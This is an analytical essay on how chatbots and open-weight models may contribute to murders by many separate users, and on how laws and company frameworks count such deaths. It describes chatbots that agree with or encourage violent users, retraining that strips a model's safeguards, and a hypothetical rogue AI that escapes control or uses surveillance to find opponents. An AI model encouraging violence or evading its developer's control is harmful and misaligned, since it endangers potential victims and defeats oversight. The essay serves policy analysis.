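Developers can make an open-weight model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. This has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of biological threats. In one case, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. But filtering was ineffective when tried for gpt-oss, and a model that lacks the knowledge can still answer questions if someone gives it a textbook.

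According to Casper and colleagues, the effects of filtering seem to last when it removes a whole technical field, but not when it targets simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to answer harmful requests. Filtering is therefore a poor remedy for violence by many separate users, because ordinary murder requires no technical knowledge that a developer could remove, and agreeing with an angry user is one of these simpler tendencies.

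Developers can also train a finished model to resist later changes. Papers that propose such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack them, the best last only several hundred steps of retraining. Even a defence that lasted thousands of steps might take only minutes and tens of dollars to undo. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removal difficult enough. Once one person has removed the safeguards, they can share the altered model with everybody else.

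Releasing a model in stages looks more useful here. A developer can first offer the model through its own service, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later. In a few months of monitoring, the developer might find that the model encourages violent users and fix this before publishing the weights. This only works if the developer looks for the problem, and few seem to test for misuse thoroughly. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer reported testing the effects of harmful retraining before release.

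### Would users move?

A provider's refusals may still stop some people even if anyone can download a model that never refuses, because the known cases suggest that many people don't look far for an alternative. Ten of the eleven attacks described earlier involved ChatGPT, although other chatbots refused less often in tests. After OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker, that user opened another ChatGPT account. These cases are a biased sample, however, because someone who uses a private model leaves no record with a provider, and investigators may never learn that the person used one.

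Research on suicide gives much stronger evidence that an obstacle can save lives even when people can get around it. Household gas in Britain used to contain carbon monoxide, which suppliers gradually removed during the 1960s and 1970s. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew (1988) found that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they rose in most other European countries. Gas accounted for more than 40% of the deaths in 1963, or about 2,300. The total fell by about 2,000, so few people can have switched to another method.

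A suicidal crisis often passes. The psychologist Richard Seiden (1978) traced 515 people who had been stopped from killing themselves at the Golden Gate Bridge. When he followed up, in many cases decades later, about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes.

The evidence on guns is weaker because it comes from comparisons between American states, which differ in many ways. Connecticut began requiring a permit to buy a handgun in 1995. Kara Rudolph and colleagues (2015) estimated that the law reduced gun homicides by 40% over the next ten years, and found no similar fall in killings without guns. Alexander McCourt and colleagues (2020) estimated a 28% reduction over a longer period, and a 47% increase in gun homicides after Missouri repealed a similar law in 2007. Some people who cannot get a gun will use a knife instead, but their attacks are less likely to kill.

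Criminologists call a switch to another method, place or time "displacement". Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder to commit. They found displacement in 26% of the comparisons they examined and a reduction in nearby crime in 27%. Most of the evaluations were about offences such as burglary and car theft, so they provide little direct evidence about murder.

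Unlike gas and guns, a chatbot is usually not a means of killing, so an attacker who is refused advice still has a weapon. Refusals will therefore probably save fewer lives than gun permits. Repairing a chatbot that encourages violence should work better, because the people it would have persuaded to kill were not looking for such a chatbot and have no reason to download another after the repair.

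In the earlier example, a 1% rise in killings by an application's users caused 610 extra deaths a year. Suppose the provider's controls prevented all of these deaths except those caused by the quarter of would-be killers who moved to an open-weight model. The controls would still save about 460 people a year.

### Weapons, warning signs and likely victims

Some barriers work regardless of what software an attacker uses. Gun permit requirements are one example. The European Union also restricts the sale of certain chemicals to the public and requires shops to report suspicious purchases. A shop assistant can notice odd behavior even if the customer planned everything on a private computer. But these controls do little about kitchen knives, and only a minority of killings in Europe and Asia involve firearms.

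Threat assessment by schools and police relies on what people notice about someone's behaviour. In a 2002 study of 37 American school attacks, the Secret Service and the Department of Education found that in 81% of them, at least one other person knew the attacker was thinking about or planning it. If that person tells a teacher or the police, a threat assessment team can talk to the student and the family and check whether there is a weapon at home, none of which a provider's reviewers can do.

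School attacks are so rare that it is hard to prove such teams prevent killings. In a randomised trial in 40 Virginia schools, Dewey Cornell and colleagues (2012) found that students who made threats were more likely to receive counselling, and less likely to get a long suspension, if their school used threat assessment guidelines. That is sensible, since most of these students are harmless, but the trial could not show whether the guidelines saved any lives. Private chatbots might also make the teams less effective, because if an attacker confides only in a chatbot, no friend will know enough to warn anybody.

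Guarding everybody is impossible, but some people are at much higher risk than others. About a fifth of homicides happen within families or couples, and often the victim or the police already know that the killer is dangerous. Courts can order an abusive partner to stay away, and some American states also make people under such orders hand over their guns. Carolina Díez and colleagues (2017) found that killings between partners were about 10% less common in states with these laws. Those states may also do other things to protect victims, so the laws may not account for the whole difference. Refuges can help too, and they work just as well when a chatbot has fed the abuser's anger.

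Several of these barriers would be useless against a rogue AI. Threat assessment relies on people such as classmates noticing a change in someone's mood, and a rogue AI has no classmates. A court order would not deter it either. Controls on dangerous materials might work, because an AI that wanted to make a physical weapon would still need to obtain the parts. Requiring sellers to verify a buyer's identity would hinder it, though it might pay someone to buy the parts or trick them into it. If it recruited people to kill for it, threat assessment could help again, because the recruits' friends and families might notice something.

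### Watching everyone

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis leads him to consider a far more intrusive barrier. In his "high-tech panopticon", everybody wears a "freedom tag", a neck-worn device with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they come in and alerts a "freedom officer" if something looks suspicious. The officer can question the wearer or send a police unit. Bostrom presents this as an extreme solution, to be weighed against the risk that a few people could devastate civilisation.

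He says the feasibility of such policing depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from harmless behaviour. All three make murder hard to police. An argument at home can become a killing within seconds, and until then it looks like many other arguments. Someone who plans a murder for weeks may still do little more than visit a relative as usual.

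False alarms would be a problem too. Suppose the software wrongly suspected each of the world's 8.2 billion people only once in ten years. Officers would receive about 2.2 million false alarms a day. There are about 1,150 murders a day, so even if the software detected every one, there would be nearly 2,000 false alarms for each correct one.

Nielsen asks whether surveillance could be designed to suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", and by "provably" he means very strong guarantees, including mathematical proofs where possible. He suggests that safe AI would not be enough if malicious people could build their own, and argues that surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing is. He is struck that companies such as Apple know more about him than East Germany's secret police knew about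 most citizens, yet seem to have done relatively little harm.

Nielsen finds it encouraging that surveillance agencies have usually had little outside oversight or effective competition, because this means there are obvious improvements to try. But he offers no design, and his idea does not fit many-user violence well. A system that detected only catastrophic weapons would miss a man planning to kill his brother. To catch him too, it would need to monitor ordinary family life, which would seem to leave little privacy to guarantee.

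A monopoly on surveillance would also be extremely valuable to anyone trying to seize power. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, describes how surveillance that is needed against dangerous individuals could suffer "mission creep" and become permanent. He rates stable worldwide totalitarianism as unlikely but potentially very severe. Even a well-intentioned government would eventually leave such a system to its successors, and a rogue AI that gained control of it could use it to find its opponents. Since society would survive many-user violence, it seems unwise to reduce that violence by making permanent dictatorship easier.

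### The case for wide access

Supporters of open-weight models argue that these models help defenders as well as attackers. Ngo makes this argument about biological weapons in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*. AISI lists other benefits: people can keep their data private, adapt the model to their needs, and rely on it without worrying that a company will change or withdraw it. Open weights also allow safety research that requires access to a model's inner workings.

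In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls for "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier without putting anyone in charge, such as secure software and better protection against airborne disease. This overlaps with Bostrom's advice to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, but Nielsen points out that neither explains how to make this profitable. Nielsen suggests that governments could tax AI companies for the harm caused by their models, including open ones. However, to tax a company for murders, a government would need to know which murders the company's model had caused.

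The Hugging Face attack partly supports the defensive argument, because the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk management, calls this overstated. He argues that a gang of hackers can change tactics in a week, whereas a hospital cannot. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. Openness therefore helps both attackers and defenders, and may give an advantage to whichever acts faster.

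A programmer can protect millions of computers by repairing a software flaw once, but no similar repair protects millions of people from being murdered by their relatives. Giving everyone a better chatbot would not make them much safer from murder, though open-weight models could help some potential victims. For example, someone planning to leave a violent partner might want advice from a model that sends no record of the conversation to a company.

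Wide access is more valuable against a seizure of power, because a small group cannot switch off models that thousands of people already hold. Commercial interests are also a reason to be suspicious of calls for restrictions. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many people in the industry sincerely worry about safety, but that cheaper open models also threaten the big American companies' business.

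Withholding the next open-weight model would do little to prevent violence by many separate users, because existing open-weight models can already advise and encourage them. The case for withholding it is stronger for hacking and biological weapons, where a new ability could let one person do enormous harm.

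## How laws and company safety rules count the deaths

Three American states have laws on catastrophic risks from AI that set a threshold of just over 50 deaths. None of these laws would treat it as a catastrophe if 1,000 people each killed one person in the same year, all with help from one chatbot.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, came first. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

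- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this definition almost word for word, as does SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

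The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets no minimum number of deaths. Companies that sign it agree to assess "systemic" risks, meaning those that come from a model's advanced capabilities and can spread widely. The code names four: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

AI companies also have their own rules for when a model needs extra safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gives similar figures as examples of a catastrophe, and adds that an AI model must have directly caused the harm. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

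| Rules | Minimum harm | Must it be one event? | Does harm done by a human user count? | Weapons or conduct covered | Do the 1,000 killings qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Yes | Mainly if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised crimes by the model, escape from control | No |
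| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same | Yes | Same | Same | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | Yes | Same | Same | No |
| EU code of practice | No number | No | Yes | The four named risks and any others the company identifies | Arguably |
| OpenAI, 2025 version | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No, but the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy | Yes | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | No |
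| Anthropic, 2023 version | Thousands of deaths, for example | Not stated | Yes, for catastrophic misuse | Misuse such as help with biological weapons, and dangerous autonomy | Probably not |

### Why the state laws miss the killings

The three state laws apply only if the model does one of three listed things, and advising or encouraging a person who then commits an ordinary murder is not on the list. The laws also require a single incident, which 1,000 murders in different places are not. None of the laws defines "single incident", so a lawyer could argue that the incident was the release of a flawed update and that all the deaths arose from it. But because of the list, the laws would not cover these killings even if the words "single incident" were deleted.

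The wording would matter more if AI agents did the killing. If each of the 1,000 users told an agent to kill somebody and the agent did it without further supervision, the killings might count as unsupervised murder by the model, but each incident would have only one victim. If one user's agent killed 51 people in a single attack, the definition could apply.

All three laws also exclude information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion would probably cover much of the advice in the known cases. It would not cover encouragement, such as telling a deluded man that his suspicions are justified, because that does not give him public information. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers an answer that gathers scattered facts and fits them to one person's plan, since the facts may be public while nothing "substantially similar" to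 the answer is.

The same laws treat rogue AI much more strictly. They require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, including any loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. A developer would have to report a model that escaped its control and injured one person, but not murders committed by 1,000 users with the model's help. The deadline for reporting is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

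That difference is partly reasonable. One injury by an escaped model could be an early sign of something far worse, whereas one murder by a chatbot user is weak evidence about future ones. A hundred such murders might be strong evidence, but California would not learn of them through this system, so the yearly summaries it will publish of reported incidents would leave them out.

SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies the law covers. This yearly review does not include the definitions that determine which harms the law covers. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A small company that built a companion chatbot on somebody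 else's model could therefore fall outside the law whatever its users did.

### New York's first version came closer

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature originally passed it, set a higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries but did not require them to come from a single incident. It also covered a model that aided and abetted a serious crime, if the model acted "with no meaningful human intervention".

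Whether a chatbot meets that condition when it answers a killer's questions is debatable. Nobody at the company intervenes in the conversation, but the user directs it. If the condition were met, the families would still have to get past a clause about harm by an "intervening human actor". Such harm counted only if:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it
- the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities
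- a better design or better safeguards could reasonably have prevented or reduced it

A court might have found that 1,000 killings met all these conditions, especially if the company knew that an update had made its chatbot endorse violence. The consequences would have been serious, because the first version also prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law dropped that ban and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

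The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the amended law drops the "substantial factor" and "probable consequence" tests, and calls the new standard broad. The standard is broader in that it accepts a looser link between a developer's actions and a disaster, but it is narrower for killings by separate users, even though it halves the number of deaths required.

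A narrow definition can also work against AI companies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill, would protect developers from liability for "critical harms" if they had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published certain safety documents. A critical harm must involve at least 100 deaths or serious injuries and, as in New York's first version, either a weapon of mass destruction or conduct without meaningful human intervention. If 1,000 ordinary murders by users did not count as critical harm, the bill would not protect the developer from lawsuits over them.

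### The European code and the companies' rules

The European code is the most likely to cover the killings, but it may not. Harmful manipulation, as the code describes it, involves strategically distorting what people believe or do, and a chatbot that agrees with everybody may not qualify because it has no strategy. However, companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public safety, and a risk is more likely to count as systemic if the model has a wide reach.

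Under the code, a single death can also be a serious incident that the company must report, if a model's involvement in an incident led to the death directly or indirectly. The 1,000 killings could therefore produce 1,000 reports to the same office, which could then notice that they had something in common. But companies would report the killings only if they learned about them and accepted that their model played a part.

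Under OpenAI's framework, 1,000 deaths fall short of "thousands", but even 5,000 killings would probably not qualify, because the framework covers only harms that people could not have caused in the same way with tools available in 2021. People could already commit murder with those tools. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Each death is irreversible, but a company that noticed the pattern in March could prevent many of the deaths later in the year.

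OpenAI's original framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a category of risk. The 2025 version dropped that category and left persuasion to the company's other policies. Persuasion was the tracked category closest to the danger of a chatbot encouraging people to kill, so the change made the company's rules on catastrophe less likely to cover that danger.

OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit users from planning murders, whatever the number of victims, under their ordinary terms of use. Before releasing a new model, each company also tests whether the model crosses its thresholds for biological weapons or hacking, and may hold the model back if it does. But a slight rise in users' willingness to kill would not cross any of these thresholds.

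### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Ordinary criminal and civil law sets no minimum number of deaths. New York's act expressly preserves everyone's rights under existing law, though it also lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. The killers would face murder charges, but it is much less clear whether the company would face any legal consequences.

Florida began testing that question in April 2026, when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened an investigation into OpenAI after ChatGPT records from the Florida State University shooting became public. FOX 13 Tampa Bay's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* reports that the state also began a criminal investigation because of the accused man's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that it had found his account after the attack and given the information to the police, according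 to WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*.

Uthmeier sued the company on 1 June. On 28 September, he asked a judge to temporarily stop it from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). WFSU's *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026) describes the request as part of the June lawsuit. The request seems poorly matched to the shooting, because a halt would leave existing models in use, and a replacement might refuse more of the dangerous requests.

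The criminal investigation was still open in September, and the company does not appear to have been charged by then. Intent would be a difficult problem for a prosecutor. Someone who helps with a crime is normally an accomplice only if they meant the crime to succeed, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the shooting to happen or to have known about it in advance. A state cannot prosecute the chatbot that produced the answers, because it is not a person.

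Uthmeier seems to want clearer powers. In September, he proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). He argued that companies must answer for how they design and control the technology and for how people use it, Espy (2026) reports in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*. Such a law could cover violence by many users without adding up the deaths, because each killing could be a separate offence. Its effect would depend on whether prosecutors had to prove that the company knew about a danger, was careless, or merely owned the chatbot.

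### Is public information a defence?

OpenAI's argument that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information is strong when anyone could have found the answer in a library. A court that rejected the argument completely would have trouble explaining why publishers of chemistry textbooks and maps are not liable too.

Publishing something openly does not always protect the publisher from a lawsuit. In 1993, a contract killer murdered three people in Silver Spring, Maryland, after following a published manual for contract killers. The victims' families sued the publisher, which conceded for the purposes of the case that it had intended criminals to use the book. In 1997, a federal appeals court ruled that freedom of speech did not prevent the lawsuit, and the publisher later settled. OpenAI has made no such concession, and its rules forbid using ChatGPT for violence, so the case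 helps the families suing OpenAI less than it might seem to.

A chatbot also replies to one person, whose earlier messages may reveal what they are planning. The more clearly a user reveals a violent purpose, the less it matters that the information was public. A librarian who hands over a map does nothing wrong, but may be at fault if the reader has just described the attack he needs it for.

Another possible defence is Section 230, an American law that shields online platforms from liability for much of what their users post. Jimmy Patronis, a Florida congressman quoted by WPTV, wants Congress to repeal it. Repeal may not be necessary in these cases, because ChatGPT writes its own replies. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it does not protect text produced by generative AI, although courts do not have to agree.

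Families can also sue over a chatbot as a defective product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims against Character.AI go ahead after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge distinguished between faults in the application's design and the ideas expressed in it. On that basis, relatives of a murder victim could argue that a chatbot was defective because it agreed with users too much or failed to end dangerous conversations. It would then matter less whether each fact the chatbot provided was already public.

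### Proving what the chatbot changed

A family must still show that the defect contributed to the death. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general probes OpenAI over alleged risks to minors* reports that at least one Florida State victim's family was preparing to sue OpenAI, and that nobody had confirmed how much ChatGPT influenced the gunman, if at all. The family's lawyer claims that OpenAI had identified the gunman as a potential risk and failed to alert the authorities. If that is true, the family could argue negligence regardless of what ChatGPT told him, but would still need to show that a warning could have prevented the attack.

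Civil courts usually ask whether something more likely than not caused an injury. This can produce odd results when a product slightly raises a common risk. Take the 1,000 killers, with R again as the factor by which the chatbot raised their risk of killing. If the courts had only these statistics, and every family sued, the results would be:

| R | Deaths the chatbot caused | Deaths the company pays for under "more likely than not" | Equivalent if it paid each family in proportion to the probability |
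|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 91 | 0 | 91 |
| 1.5 | 333 | 0 | 333 |
| 2.5 | 600 | 1,000 | 600 |

At an R of 1.1, every family would lose even though the chatbot had caused 91 deaths. If R were 2.5, they would all win, including the families of the 400 people who would have died anyway. Proportional payment would make the total correct, but it would pay families whose relatives the chatbot had not harmed and underpay the rest.

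Real trials would have chat logs, medical records and witnesses, so some families could show much more than a statistical average. But all of them would still face the problem that the killer deliberately chose to kill. Courts often treat such a choice as breaking the chain of causation between a company's carelessness and the victim's death, unless the company should have foreseen it.

A court has moved away from proof in each individual case before. In 1980, California's Supreme Court let women harmed by DES, a drug given to their mothers during pregnancy, recover damages from manufacturers according to their market shares, even though the women could not find out which company had made the pills. DES was strongly linked to their injuries. The chatbot problem is almost the reverse, because the provider is known but the chatbot's link to the violence is weak.

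A state can sue over harm to the community as a whole instead of over one victim at a time. Arradondo, in *Florida attorney general investigates OpenAI, claims ChatGPT assisted FSU mass shooter*, quotes Tim Kaye, a law professor at Stetson University, who suggests that Florida could do this under the old doctrine of public nuisance. Kaye points out that the attorney general aims to prevent future harm, while families have to show that the chatbot contributed to what one person did.

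American states used a similar approach against tobacco companies, suing over the total cost of treating sick smokers. In 1998, the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The states had strong statistical evidence because smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer many times over, whereas a 1% rise in murders caused by a chatbot would be almost undetectable. Courts may also refuse to extend the doctrine. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million public nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers.

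### Should the law add up deaths across users?

Deaths from separate attacks should arguably be added together, because a company chooses one design for all its users. If that choice leads to 1,000 deaths, it seems arbitrary to treat it less seriously than a choice that leads to 51 deaths in one afternoon. The present thresholds also give companies a reason to concentrate on rare disasters, since a safety team with limited time will test for what the law and its own framework measure.

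The usual objection is that companies should not be liable when people use their general-purpose tools to commit ordinary crimes. When a murderer drives to a victim or arranges a meeting by phone, nobody prosecutes the car manufacturer or the phone company. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack in Istanbul had sued social media companies because the Islamic State used their services. The court ruled unanimously that offering a service to the general public did not amount to aiding the attack, and compared the platforms to phones and email.

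A simple count of deaths would be unfair to a popular chatbot. The 1.2 billion users in the earlier example would commit about 61,000 killings a year even without the chatbot. If the killer had first asked it a useful question in only one in 1,000 of those killings, the count would be 61, which is above the catastrophe threshold of 50. Any sufficiently popular product, including a search engine, would pass the threshold in the same way.

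Governments add up road deaths, so the comparison with cars helps AI companies less than it might seem to. A faulty ignition switch in some General Motors cars could shut off the engine and stop the airbags from working. The resulting deaths happened in separate crashes over about a decade, many with other contributing causes. The company's compensation fund accepted 124 death claims. In 2015 the company paid $900 million to settle a federal criminal case, but it was not held responsible for drivers who deliberately ran people over.

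Supporters of AI regulation also use the comparison. The Daily Herald quotes Daniel Didech, a sponsor of the Illinois law, as saying that governments responded to cars, electricity and air travel by "building safeguards" instead of banning them or leaving them alone. Most car safety rules, such as those on seat belts, deal with deaths that happen one or two at a time, while his law counts only deaths that happen all at once.

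The distinction between a defect and ordinary use can apply to chatbots. Giving a killer the same facts as a reference book is close to the ordinary use of a general tool. Telling an unstable person that a relative deserves to die, or offering him further help after he reveals a plan, looks more like a defect. A threshold based on total deaths should count only those connected with a specific defect, and a high number alone should not make the company liable.

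The threshold for starting an investigation should be lower than the one for punishment, as it is in drug regulation. American drug companies must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days, whether or not they think the drug was responsible, and the regulator looks for patterns. Twenty reports of killings after similar conversations could justify examining the model and its updates, even if the reports didn't prove that the model had caused any of the killings. Holding the company liable could still require evidence that the fault existed and that the company knew or should have known about it.

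A system in which companies report their users' violence could discourage them from looking for it, since a company that never checked would have nothing to report. Police and coroners would therefore need to be able to file reports too. They often have the killer's phone, while the company may know only an account name.
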